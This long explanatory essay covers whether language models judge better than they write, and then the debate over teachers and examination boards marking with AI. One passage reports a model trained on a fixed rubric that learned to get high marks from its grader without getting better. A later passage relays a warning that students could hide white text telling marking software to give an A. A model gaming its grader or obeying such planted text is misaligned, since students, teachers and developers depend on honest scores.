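Stories have no answer key, but a model may still identify the better of two. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen3 models wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and picked the overall winner. GPT-5.2, as an outside judge, usually chose the winner over a single attempt. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter model.

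They then used the smaller model's own judgments to train it:

1. The model writes several stories for one prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model compares each pair on one criterion from a rubric.
3. Each story's reward is the share of the other stories that it beats.
4. After every 100 training steps, the researchers add a criterion. The newest one counts for half of the reward and the earlier ones share the rest.

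People preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time. This is better evidence than GPT-5.2's verdicts, because two language models may favor the same things when human readers do not. It doesn't show that the stories were good, since the original was a small model.

The changing criteria mattered. When the researchers instead trained a model to score well on a fixed rubric, its scores rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. The model had learned to get high marks from its grader, much as nonsense essays got high marks from e-rater.

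### Proofs in ordinary language

A proof assistant such as Lean can check a formal proof exactly, but most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on writing such proofs for 245 statements at undergraduate or doctoral-exam level, and on marking 888 machine-written proofs that experts had already checked. For full credit, a marker had to reach the correct verdict and give sound reasons for it.

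The researchers compared the two skills on 31 doctoral-level problems that appeared in both tests. The table shows results for four of the models. The overall marking score is the harmonic mean of the two columns before it, so a model can't score well by accepting everything.

| Model | Proofs written correctly | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Overall marking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
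| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 62% | 53% | 64% | 58 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 96% | 47% | 63 |
| GLM-5.2 | 36% | 82% | 58% | 68 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6% | 96% | 32% | 49 |

GPT-5.5 wrote the most correct proofs but came eighth out of 11 as a marker, while GLM-5.2 came first. Across the models, the rank correlation between writing proofs and marking them was only 0.21. Better provers were better at rejecting invalid proofs, with a correlation of 0.78, but some of them also rejected many valid ones. In the full marking test, GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 cases it was too strict about details such as notation or steps that mathematicians usually leave out.

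These correlations cover only 11 models and 31 problems. A specially trained language model marked the proofs the models wrote, so the writing scores may contain marking errors. Still, the results count against assuming that the model that is best at mathematics must also be best at marking.

### Why should there be a gap?

Judging a story is usually said to be easier than writing one because writing, like solving a puzzle, requires a search through many possibilities and judging does not. Motwani and colleagues also argue from learning theory that a system needs fewer examples to learn to tell good work from bad than to learn to produce good work.

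In 2024 Kaya Stechly, Karthik Valmeekam and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University disputed the comparison with complexity theory. In that theory, the checker is a program that carries out specific steps, like the Sudoku checker that compares pairs of cells. A language model produces both its answers and its verdicts by predicting text based on its training, and nothing forces it to carry out the steps of a check. They argued that if the model is only retrieving something that resembles a right answer, it doesn't matter that checking takes fewer steps.

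"On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning Tasks" tested GPT-4 on graph colouring, planning and a game that requires making 24 from four numbers. GPT-4's results got much worse when it criticised its own answers and much better when an exact checker criticised them. Most of the improvement remained when the prompt simply told GPT-4 to try again until the checker accepted its answer.

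They were right that complexity theory cannot establish that a language model has a gap. The theory describes how the number of steps in a task grows with the size of the input, and a model can make mistakes even on a short check. The results on facts also support them. Models check facts better than they recall them, but recalling a fact, such as the cure for a disease, does not involve searching through possible solutions that the model could test, so this gap must have another cause. Davidson and colleagues compare the gap to the difference in human memory between recognising a name on a list and recalling it unaided.

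Their conclusion about self-criticism applies less well to newer models. Many of these reason at length before giving a verdict, so they can work through a check in writing, step by step. The small storytelling model also improved by using its own judgments, which suggests those judgments contained useful information. But reasoning also improves production. When GPT-5.1 had time to think, the gap between how well it could judge words for a list and how well it could produce them almost disappeared.

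The objection still holds in part, because a model that checks its own work may repeat the mistake it made when producing it. This kind of shared error makes a marker worse than Chen and Wei's formula predicts. Feng and colleagues cite evidence that self-checking helps less the more similar the generator and verifier are. They therefore trained three different small models together and took the final answer from one that had seen the others' attempts. Accuracy on mathematics problems rose by two to four percentage points and the average gap shrank by 26% to 40%, without any answer key. As late as October 2026, *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* treated it as already known that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without dependable outside feedback.

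*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) accepts that a model should be better at grading proofs than at finding them, but only when it has to mark a proof simply right or wrong. A model that cannot solve the problem may detect a gap in a proof but be unable to determine whether one more line would fill it or the whole approach cannot work. It then has no sound basis for giving partial credit, such as four points out of seven, or for telling the writer how close the proof is to working.

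### Models that produce better than they judge

In 2023 Peter West and colleagues reported that models such as GPT-4 and the image generator Midjourney could produce work that matched or beat people's, but did worse than people at choosing the right option from several or answering questions about work the models had just produced. They called this the "generative AI paradox". They suggested that training teaches a model to reproduce expert work directly, whereas people usually need to understand a subject before they can do expert work in it.

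This conflicts with the other findings less directly than it seems to. West and colleagues compared models with people, while the generation-verification gap is the difference between how well a model writes and how well that same model judges. A model could write better than people and judge worse than they do, yet still judge more accurately than it writes.

Production can also be easier than judgment in a stricter sense. The owner of an RSA key can easily make a number with exactly two large prime factors, but nobody knows a quick way to tell whether a large number from somebody else has this form. Production is easier here because the producer can stick to examples it knows how to make, while the judge must handle any number it is given.

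That may help explain GPT-5.5's results on proofs. Structural errors, such as incomplete arguments, accounted for only 2 of the 94 failures in its own proofs, but 25 of the 112 invalid proofs it accepted as a marker. Kong and colleagues conclude that a model can avoid an error in its own work without being able to detect it in someone else's. The comparison is loose, because the proofs it marked came from various models, some of which made structural errors much more often.

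## Teachers who mark with AI and forbid students to write with it

Language models can mark and write essays, so a school that has one must decide who may use it and for what. Students have noticed that some teachers now mark with AI but forbid their students to write with it.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Al-Sibai, in *Hypocrite Teachers Are Telling Students Not to Use AI*, quotes Aidan, a high-school student who asks why teachers can be lazy and let AI grade when students have put in the work. Aidan takes the message to be "I am your superior, I can use A.I. and you can't". In Edutopia's *What Worries Me About Teachers' Use of AI* (2026), an English teacher describes a similar reaction from a student, who calls teachers' use of AI "just another way that teachers are being hypocrites".

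A teacher wrote to Appiah about a department whose 13-year-old students had signed a contract not to use AI for an essay, though many used it anyway. Meanwhile, some of the staff gave their marking guide to an AI platform, which graded papers within minutes and let them transfer the grades to their records. The teacher called this hypocritical, arguing that a student who makes an effort deserves the teacher's undivided attention. In a survey reported in Schools Week's *Two in five teachers feel they're cheating when using AI*, 44% of teachers said that using AI for core teaching tasks felt like cheating.

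Students can object to this arrangement even if the software marks well. Teachers use it because marking is tedious and they have too much of it, but students can say the same about essays. If overwork excuses a teacher, it ought to excuse a student too. Schools also justify the ban on grounds of honesty, and a teacher who passes off a machine's comments as their own seems to break the same rule. Because teachers make the rule and punish students who break it, they have more reason than anyone to follow it.

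### Practice and evidence

Appiah replies that only the students need the practice. The teacher may use the software because it can serve the students well, while a student who uses it to write loses something. On this view, overwork is not an excuse for either of them. Appiah also expects the teacher to go through the annotated essays, check the software's judgments and note problems to raise in class.

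A Sacramento teacher quoted by Al-Sibai defends marking with AI while forbidding students to write with it, on the grounds that teachers have earned credentials and already know how to write. A degree matters to this argument only as evidence that the teacher no longer needs to practice writing, though Aidan might hear it as another appeal to rank.

But Appiah's argument gives students who already write very well little reason to write another essay unaided. Daisy Christodoulou offers a reason in *If students are banned from using AI*, published by No More Marking, the assessment company she works for. She distinguishes the *sample*, the test itself, from the *domain*, the student's wider understanding. A school's only use for thirty essays on the same topic is to learn about the students who wrote them.

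Suppose a student can spell 1,200 of the 2,000 words in a course. On a spelling test of 20 words picked at random, they will usually score around 12, so the teacher can estimate that they know about 60% of the list. If the student used a spellchecker, they would score 20 whether they knew 200 of the words or all of them, and the teacher couldn't use the score to estimate how many of the other 1,980 they knew. If the teacher uses software to count the correct spellings, the score is still 12 and supports the same estimate.

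Christodoulou compares teachers with accountants. She would be happy for her accountant to use AI to process a tax return ten times faster and charge less, as long as the accountant caught any mistakes and took responsibility for them. She wants the same from marking, which is valuable for its results, such as accurate marks and prompt feedback.

Research on assisted work supports her point about samples. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period when they could ask AI for help. Those who asked for help did worse once it was removed, and predictions based on their assisted results overestimated how well they would do alone. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. The results suggest that qualifying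 rounds without AI can distinguish programmers who use AI to learn more from those who use it to avoid practising, even though both can produce the same work with AI.

The two replies cover different kinds of schoolwork. Appiah's argument applies even to a practice draft that nobody marks, because the student learns by writing it. Christodoulou's argument applies to a final examination, even if it teaches the student very little, because the examiners need to know what the student can do. Much homework both teaches students and provides evidence for a grade, so both arguments apply to it.

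### Trainee teachers and professional writers

We can test these replies by reversing the roles. Suppose a trainee teacher has to mark ten essays as part of an examination in marking. If AI does it, the marks may be accurate, but the examiners learn nothing about whether the trainee can mark. A professional writer, by contrast, can use AI to write a product description unless they have promised not to, because the client wants a good description, not evidence of how well the writer would do alone.

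| Activity | Someone learning it or under assessment in it | Someone working for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | student writing an essay: no AI | professional writer: AI allowed |
| Marking | trainee in a marking examination: no AI | experienced teacher: AI allowed if the marks are right |

So whether AI use is acceptable depends on who is learning the skill or having it assessed, not on whether the task is writing or marking. A student who has written a practice essay may ask AI to mark it, because the student is not trying to learn marking. This changes if the class is learning to judge each other's drafts. In *The Dangers of using AI to Grade*, Watkins describes a Californian scheme called PAIRR that handles this well. Students review each other's drafts first, then get an AI review of the same drafts and compare the two reviews before revising.

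A school could therefore bar everyone from using AI for a skill they are learning or being assessed on. This answers Aidan better than an appeal to credentials does, because the same rule would apply to teachers when they were in training.

Some evidence suggests that experience matters in this way. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which practice with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In *GenAI-Supported Flipped Learning in Preservice Chemistry Teacher Education*, trainee teachers who prepared with generative AI designed worse lessons than those who prepared by reading. Neither study was about marking, though, and the second did not assign participants at random.

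### What students learn when they use AI

Appiah's reply assumes that students learn less when AI does their work. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in mathematics lessons at a Turkish high school in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). A journal published the results in 2025. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

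In each session, students first solved practice problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam without any aids. During practice, one group also had GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which also used GPT-4 but had instructions, written with teachers' help, to give hints instead of solutions. A third group had no AI. The table compares the first two groups with the third.

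| AI during practice | Practice problems | Exam without aids |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% better | 17% worse |
| GPT Tutor | 127% better | about the same |

Students with GPT Base often asked for the answers and copied them, but they did not think they had learned any less. Those with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or tried the problems themselves.

Contractor and Reyes got a more favourable result with an ordinary chatbot. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. Half the rooms, chosen at random, allowed AI. Everyone then took a test without it. Students in the AI rooms scored 7.2 percentage points higher, against an average of 56.3% in the other rooms. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, although that difference was only marginally significant, and their unaided essays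 were somewhat better.

The benefit seems to depend on what the students asked AI to do. Most of those who used it had it explain things. The few who had it do the work handed in much better essays on the day, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than those of students who had been denied AI. This comparison is weak on its own, because there were probably fewer than ten of these students and they had chosen how to use AI. But Contractor and Reyes also found six experiments that randomly steered learners towards using AI as a tutor, and in four of them this raised later test scores. Across 14 other experiments on AI and learning, the average effect was +0.19 standard deviations.

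Those students also had a fixed period to work in, so they used the time they saved on writing to read and search. Students working at home can finish early. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county over 30 months, comparing changes in students' results after they started using AI with changes among students who never used it. Within six months, users' homework scores had risen by 18% and their average time for an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45, while their scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. About 81% of users finished so quickly, and with such high marks, that they were probably having AI do their homework. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about as well in exams.

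Nobody randomly assigned these students to use AI. If some of them took it up because they were losing interest in school, their exam results would have fallen anyway, and the method would have attributed the drop to AI.

FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* describes a study that compared two kinds of exercise on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. Students can paste a word problem into a chatbot, but for a graphing problem they have to draw the graph in ALEKS itself. After ChatGPT appeared, the share of word problems that students answered correctly in supervised placement tests fell from about 80% to about 60%, while their results on graphing problems did not fall. A general decline in motivation or teaching would probably have affected both. The researchers could not see whether students were using AI, but it is hard to think of another explanation.

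There is less evidence on essays, which Appiah's correspondent was worried about. *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes* (2026) describes Fan and colleagues' randomized study of 117 university students. The essays of students who had ChatGPT improved more, but these students did not differ significantly from the other groups in how much knowledge they gained or how well they could apply it elsewhere.

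These findings justify forbidding students to hand their practice over to AI, but not forbidding them to use it for explanations. Many schools seem to forbid both. In the Department for Education's *School and college voice* (2026), a survey of teachers in England, more than 70% said that pupils could not use generative AI in the work they were set. Only 3% of primary and 19% of secondary teachers said that they could. A teacher who enforces a complete ban while using AI freely needs a better argument than Appiah's. Heather Van Otterloo, a Missouri teacher interviewed in Schwartz's *Is It Ethical to Use AI to Grade?* (2025), is more consistent. She uses AI to help mark essays and lets her students use it for research and for organising their ideas.

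### Being read by a person

Christodoulou admits one flaw in her comparison with accountants. She doesn't care how much human attention her tax return gets, but a ten-year-old cares a great deal whether the teacher has read their story. Chad Hemmelgarn, an Ohio teacher whom Schwartz interviewed, thinks that students make themselves vulnerable when they hand in a big piece of writing, and that a teacher who did not read it would betray their trust.

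Christodoulou's company tries to meet this objection by having two teachers read and judge every piece, with AI judgments as a supplement. The teachers record spoken comments, and the AI combines them into a written paragraph for the student and a summary for the teacher. Christodoulou says this is quicker and more accurate than ordinary marking, though her company sells the system. In Research Schools Network's *Why teachers are embracing No More Marking's AI tool*, every teacher interviewed said the system had reduced their workload.

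Teachers can save time even while reading twice as many essays, because writing comments often takes longer than reading. Jen Roberts, a Californian teacher with 180 students, told Schwartz that "it's not the grading that takes time. It's the feedback". For short practice pieces, she reads the student's paragraph and scores it from 1 to 4, then asks AI for its own score and comments. She pastes in the AI's praise if she gave a 4, or its criticism if she gave a 2 or 3. This can cut her marking time by 70% to 80%.

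A person reads the students' work in both schemes. In No More Marking's system, the comments start from what a teacher said about the piece, whereas Roberts's students get comments that a machine wrote and their teacher selected. That difference may matter to a student who wants to know what the teacher thought. Some of Van Otterloo's students objected at first, thinking she was being lazy, but stopped once they saw how much feedback they got and how fast.

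### What teachers learn by marking

The claim that teachers don't need practice in grading is also questionable. In Edutopia's *A Case for Human Evaluation of Student Work* (2026), a teacher with 20 years' experience calls marking her richest source of professional development. She starts reading one class's work while later classes are still doing the same task, so she can change her instructions that day if they confused students. However good she is at grading, she cannot know in advance what this year's students will misunderstand.

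Teachers would keep some of this by following Appiah's advice to go through the annotated essays, or by reading everything. They would lose most of it if they looked only at a table of marks.

Experienced people can also lose skills they stop using. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an early draft of the Turkish study, mentions that US aviation authorities told pilots to rely less on autopilot so they could still fly when it failed. Sina Rismanchian, who led the ALEKS study, told FutureEd that after several months of having ChatGPT polish his papers, he felt he could no longer write and stopped using it for that. Teachers who are supposed to catch an AI's marking errors also have to stay good at marking. Some of the 12 teachers who tried an AI feedback tool for *They Want You To Read Their Work* (2025) feared such tools would deskill the profession, though they thought AI could save time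 and make feedback less subjective.

FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* reports on a randomized trial with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Half of the teaching conditions included an AI assistant, which teachers used mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. After ten weeks, the students of teachers with the assistant found their classes less enjoyable and less interesting. Average exam results did not change, but they fell among students whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial. The trial was not about marking, but it shows that students can be worse off when qualified teachers delegate work to AI.

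### Secrecy and mistakes

Neither reply to the hypocrisy charge justifies teachers hiding their use of AI. Nolan (2025) reports in *'It's just bots talking to bots'* that a student at Northeastern University demanded her tuition fees back after discovering that her professor had secretly used AI to write course notes. In a 2024 survey cited in the Edutopia article on teachers' use of AI, 48% of educators thought they did not need to disclose using it for grading and feedback. Teachers who expect students to be open about AI have little excuse for not disclosing their own use, since doing so takes almost no effort.

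Ron Martinez, who teaches English at a Brazilian university, told Nolan that he explains his use of AI to his students. He marks their work himself and then compares his marks with a language model's. One comparison made him realise he had undervalued a student who never spoke in class. He has changed several grades after making these comparisons, mostly upwards.

Mistakes are a harder problem because they mostly harm the student, even though the teacher chose the software. A student who relies on a bad chatbot gets a bad essay of their own making, but bad marking software gives them a wrong grade through a teacher's choice. Christodoulou's rule that the professional is responsible for errors helps only if someone notices them. Unlike someone who can take their taxes to another accountant, a student can seldom choose who marks their work.

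The errors may also affect some groups of students more than others. Schwartz reports that researchers at ETS had ChatGPT score more than 13,000 essays that experts had already marked out of six. On average, it gave white, Black and Hispanic students 0.9 points less than the experts did, and Asian American students 1.1 points less. Roberts replies that teachers have favourites too, and Martinez's experience supports her. That is a good reason to compare a teacher's marks with a machine's, but it doesn't justify using the machine's alone.

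Students seem to accept AI marking when little depends on it. In *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026), some were happy to use an automatic grader for practice but wanted a person to confirm any grade that counted. *From Novelty to Normalisation* (2026) surveyed people at a university between 2024 and 2026 and found that trust in AI for marking stayed very low among both students and staff.

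A human check can also become a formality. A teaching assistant told Nolan about using ChatGPT to grade 70 to 90 papers while studying full time and working. The assistant reviewed and edited the results, but had used ChatGPT to avoid reading 90 papers. Matt Johnson, one of the ETS researchers, worries that seeing the AI's assessment first could lead teachers to favour what the AI scores highly. Roberts avoids this by deciding on her own score before getting the AI's, which seems safer than Appiah's suggestion of reviewing essays that the AI has already annotated.

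### When both sides use AI

In 2022, Mike Sharples imagined students using AI to write assignments and teachers using it to assess them, and concluded, "Nobody learns, nobody gains." Watkins, who teaches writing at the University of Mississippi, quotes this prediction and thinks it is coming true. He also warns that students could hide tiny white text in an essay telling the marking software to give it an A.

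Defenders of AI marking can reply that the student's use of AI causes most of the harm in this exchange. If students write their own essays and an AI gives them useful comments, they still learn something. Sharples's prediction therefore supports keeping the rule against writing with AI, and the charge of hypocrisy doesn't justify dropping it. If the teacher's use is wrong, the teacher should stop, because letting students skip their practice would leave them worse off.

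But teachers and students may influence each other's behaviour. Rob Anthony, who teaches at a business school, told Nolan that some lecturers see no point in reading work that students did not write. Students who believe that nobody reads their essays have a similar excuse for not writing them. Bans are not preventing students from using AI. According to Teacher Tapp's *Neurodivergent teachers, cheating with AI, devices in schools* (2026), the share of secondary teachers surveyed who reported a student using AI without permission rose from 15% in 2023 to 58% in 2026. Christodoulou proposes returning to closely supervised, in-person assessments. That would protect the evidence for grades, but students would still have to choose to practise at home.

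### How many teachers mark with AI

Far more teachers use AI than mark with it. The share of American teachers using AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 61% in 2025 (Langreo, 2026, *More Teachers Are Using AI in Their Classrooms. Here's Why*). In the National Education Union's *State of education*, a survey of 9,408 teachers in English state schools, 76% used it, up from 53% a year earlier. Irwin Mitchell's *Education sector* (2026) reports that only 7% in the same survey used it for marking.

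Other surveys give very different figures. Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025) asked American teachers how often they used AI for each part of their job. Wespieser's *From novelty to normal* (2026) reports on a large panel of teachers in England.

| Source | Teachers counted | Share using AI for marking |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | all US teachers surveyed | 16% at least monthly |
| Department for Education, December 2025 | primary teachers in England who had used generative AI | 8% |
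| Department for Education, December 2025 | secondary teachers in England who had used generative AI | 34% |
| Wespieser, November–December 2025 | teachers in England who had used AI for schoolwork | 46% |
| Irwin Mitchell, 2026 | union members in English state schools | 7% |

The figures disagree partly because of the survey questions. The Department for Education put marking in the same category as assessments, plagiarism checks and feedback, so a teacher who had only used AI to check for plagiarism would be counted with those who mark with it. Wespieser's 46% is hard to reconcile with the same article's conclusion that most use of AI is for preparation and documentation, not marking. The figure may include teachers who had tried it once.

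Teachers' use of AI for grading also varies with the stakes. In an American survey from autumn 2024 that Schwartz cites, 13% of the teachers who used AI used it to grade low-stakes work and 3% used it to grade high-stakes work.

Most American teachers have to decide for themselves whether to use AI for grading and feedback. *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026) surveyed 2,069 teachers in February and March 2026 and found that 58% had received no guidance on this. Among those who had received some, 36% said it encouraged them to use AI for grading, 10% said it discouraged them, and 54% said it did neither.

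## Public examinations: legal limits on machine marking

A teacher can correct a bad machine mark on a homework essay. A wrong mark in a public examination is harder to correct and may deprive a candidate of a university place, so governments regulate how examination boards produce marks. They often give less attention to software that writes. European Union law puts a program that marks a school-leaving essay in a heavily regulated class of AI, but not a general chatbot that could write the same essay.

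### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 classes certain uses of AI as *high-risk*. The classification depends on what a system is for, not on how well it works. Annex III of the Act lists the uses. Limante (2026), in *AI in Education*, quotes the part on education, which covers systems intended to:

- decide admissions or assign people to institutions;
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning;
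- assess what level of education a person should receive or can access;
- detect prohibited behaviour during tests.

Examination marking comes under the second item. Under the last item, software that catches a candidate using a chatbot in a test is high-risk. The chatbot itself is not, although the examination's own rules forbid the candidate to use it. The EU AI Act singles out education because, according to its *Recital 56*, these systems can determine the course of a person's education and career.

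Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its training data for bias, document how it works and state how accurate it is. The system must keep logs and allow a person to oversee and overrule it, but the Act does not require a person to mark every paper. An examination board that uses such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell candidates about it. People also have a right to an explanation when a decision based on the system significantly affects them.

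Article 6(3), which Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces as amended, exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk because they do not materially influence the decision. It covers four kinds of work:

| Exempt work | Possible example in an examination |
|---|---|
| a narrow procedural task | sorting scanned pages by question |
| improving something a person has already finished | tidying the wording of an examiner's comments |
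| detecting departures from earlier decisions | flagging marks that break an examiner's usual pattern |
| preparing for an assessment | transcribing handwriting |

The third example resembles one in the Act's recitals about a teacher's grading pattern. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, and makers who rely on it must document why it applies. Software that checks an examiner's marks can therefore be exempt from the high-risk rules, but software that awards the marks generally cannot.

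These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. So in December 2026 an examination board in the EU can still use a marking system that does not meet the high-risk requirements.

### Decisions made solely by computer

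The board must already obey the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Nowak case in 2017 that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Failing a school-leaving examination would very probably qualify. There are three exceptions:

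- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has given explicit consent.

Under Article 22's exceptions for contract and consent, the person can still demand human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. Consent is a poor basis for a compulsory examination, because candidates cannot freely refuse, and Article 22 makes no exception for accurate software. A government that wanted software alone to mark such an examination would therefore probably need to pass a law authorising it.

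A board might try to avoid the rule by having an examiner approve each machine mark with a click. The Court of Justice made this riskier in 2023, when it held that an automatic credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. The same reasoning could apply to a machine's mark that examiners almost always accept.

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act permits most significant automated decisions if people receive notice, can put their case and can get a person to review the result. In England, the examinations regulator sets a stricter limit on machine marking.

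### Ofqual's rule against AI as the sole marker

Ofqual regulates about 240 awarding organisations in England, which issue some 11 million certificates a year. In September 2023, it wrote to all of them to confirm that using AI as the sole marker of students' work breaks its rules (Ofqual, 2024). In Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026), two of its staff call AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking". Ofqual updated its 2024 AI policy in July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to a notice reposted in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*.

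Ofqual's reasoning rests partly on its definition of an assessor. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* quotes this definition as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which excludes a program however well it marks. Ofqual also thinks that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make machine marks unfair, and it wants more evidence before trusting AI with such important decisions. Better software could address some of these concerns, but Ofqual would still have to change its rules.

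Computers can still mark multiple-choice papers. Ofqual does not count marking software as AI if human experts set the marking scheme and the software cannot depart from it. The experts exercise their judgment when they write the answer key, and the computer only compares candidates' answers with it.

Ofqual also welcomes AI for training examiners and checking their marks. The rule against AI marking therefore still allows a program to mark every script a second time and alert a senior examiner to large differences.

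The e-Assessment Association's *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues for faster adoption. The association, which represents people and companies in digital assessment, points out that human examiners tire and drift from the marking standard. It mentions a project in which AI marked tens of thousands of answers, agreed with the benchmark marks on more than 91% of them, and referred doubtful ones to people. This is a good argument for testing such systems, but the agreement figure does not show how large the errors were or which candidates they affected.

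The objection by Ofqual staff that language models lack "true semantic understanding" is weaker than Ofqual's other arguments. Williamson notes in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for Ofqual, that the established methods for judging automated marking require evidence that the marks measure the right things, are fair to different groups and have acceptable consequences, but do not require human-like understanding.

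### Separate rules for candidates and markers

The Joint Council for Qualifications (JCQ), which represents the largest examination boards in the United Kingdom, has rules on AI for candidates and for the teachers who mark their coursework.

Candidates cannot use AI in a written examination. In coursework they may sometimes use it, for example to look for information, but they must acknowledge it and can earn marks only for their own work. According to FE Week, candidates commit malpractice if their use of AI means they have not "independently demonstrated their own attainment". Ofqual's chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, has warned that candidates who hide AI help in coursework could lose an entire A-level or GCSE, the main school qualifications in England (Tes, *Ofqual*, 2026).

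Teachers may use AI to help mark coursework but must not rely on it alone, according to the summary in Haileybury Turnford's *JCQ updated AI rules and guidance May 2025* (2025). Individual awarding bodies add their own conditions. Under NCFE's *Using AI to assist marking and feedback*, schools and colleges don't need permission to use AI for marking, but must inform NCFE. City & Guilds requires assessors to review every submission in full, which it admits may reduce the time AI saves.

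The rules on candidates' work and the rules on marking serve different purposes. A candidate who hands in a chatbot's essay, however good, breaks the rules because the examiners want to know what the candidate can do. Marking is meant to produce the right result, so a teacher who copies down a chatbot's marks, even if they are all right, breaks the rules only because Ofqual requires a person's judgment. Digital Watch's *England's Ofqual advises awarding bodies on AI risks in qualifications* notes that some qualifications may require candidates to use AI, because skill with AI is part of what they test.

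English rules are therefore not always stricter about marking, since they ban candidates from using AI in the examination hall but allow examiners to use it as an aid. The restrictions on coursework are also likely to tighten. In Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026), dated 18 November, Bauckham announced that Ofqual would soon propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three A-level English subjects. His reason was that it is increasingly difficult to tell reliably whether unsupervised extended writing is entirely the student's own.

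### Automated scoring in Texas

Texas, by contrast, adopted machine marking after a 2023 redesign of its state school tests, known as STAAR, added six to seven times more written questions. The Austin Chronicle reports that human scoring of the new test would have cost up to $20 million more a year. The Texas Education Agency began using an automated scoring engine for written answers in December 2023 and used it for the main tests in spring 2024.

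To train the engine, the agency collected about 3,000 answers and had people score them twice, as The Texas Tribune (2024) describes. The engine learned to predict those scores from features of the writing and its meaning, much as earlier essay scorers did. An answer now goes through these steps:

1. The engine scores the answer and calculates how confident it is that a human scorer would give the same score. According to the San Antonio Report, it does not score tests in Spanish.
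2. Answers with low confidence go to a human scorer. So do unusual ones, which ESC Region 13's *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions & Facts* lists. They include answers that are very short, off topic, repetitive or mostly copied from the question.
3. The agency sends further answers to people as a check, so that they score at least 25% in total.
4. Staff use the human scores to monitor the engine throughout the scoring period.

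Up to three-quarters of the answers may therefore receive only a machine's score. Ofqual's rules would not allow this in England. The engine's scoring formula came from training, so it would be hard to describe as a fixed scheme set by human experts.

The agency needed far fewer scorers, though reported figures differ. The Texas Tribune gives about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The Austin Chronicle, citing the agency, reports that the number fell by almost 10,000 from about 15,000, with net savings of about $9.8 million.

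The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the automated scoring engine met the agency's criteria on every question in a random sample of answers. The engine did poorly on answers it had marked as low-confidence, which the agency takes as a good sign because it sends those answers to human scorers. That interpretation is reasonable, but the agency was judging its own system by its own criteria. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, objected that the engine could repeat biases in the human scores and encourage formulaic writing. It also complained that the agency had not yet released a promised technical report.

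Families and school districts who doubt a score can ask for rescoring, for a fee that the state waives if the score rises. Press reports in autumn 2024 said that the Dallas school district had asked for about 4,600 reading tests to be rescored, and that more than 40% received higher scores.

A district that pays for unsuccessful requests will choose tests it thinks were marked too low, so the 40% is not the engine's error rate across all answers. Two human scorers also often disagree about the same essay. But the figure does show that appeals can change many results, and it suggests that students whose schools cannot afford to look for errors are more likely to be left with them. The scores matter to schools too. The Austin Chronicle reports that the state took over four districts within months because of low results.

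### Would greater accuracy answer the objections?

European lawmakers, Ofqual and the Texas critics share several concerns about machine marking, and better software would help with some of these much more than others.

*Bias* is the concern that accuracy could do most to remove, because there would be no bias if every mark were right. But the software must be accurate for every group. Suppose a program marks 950 candidates perfectly and gives six marks too few to each of 50 who write in a second language. Its average error is only 0.3 marks, yet it is unfair to the 50. A program could also agree perfectly with human examiners and still be biased, if the examiners were prejudiced.

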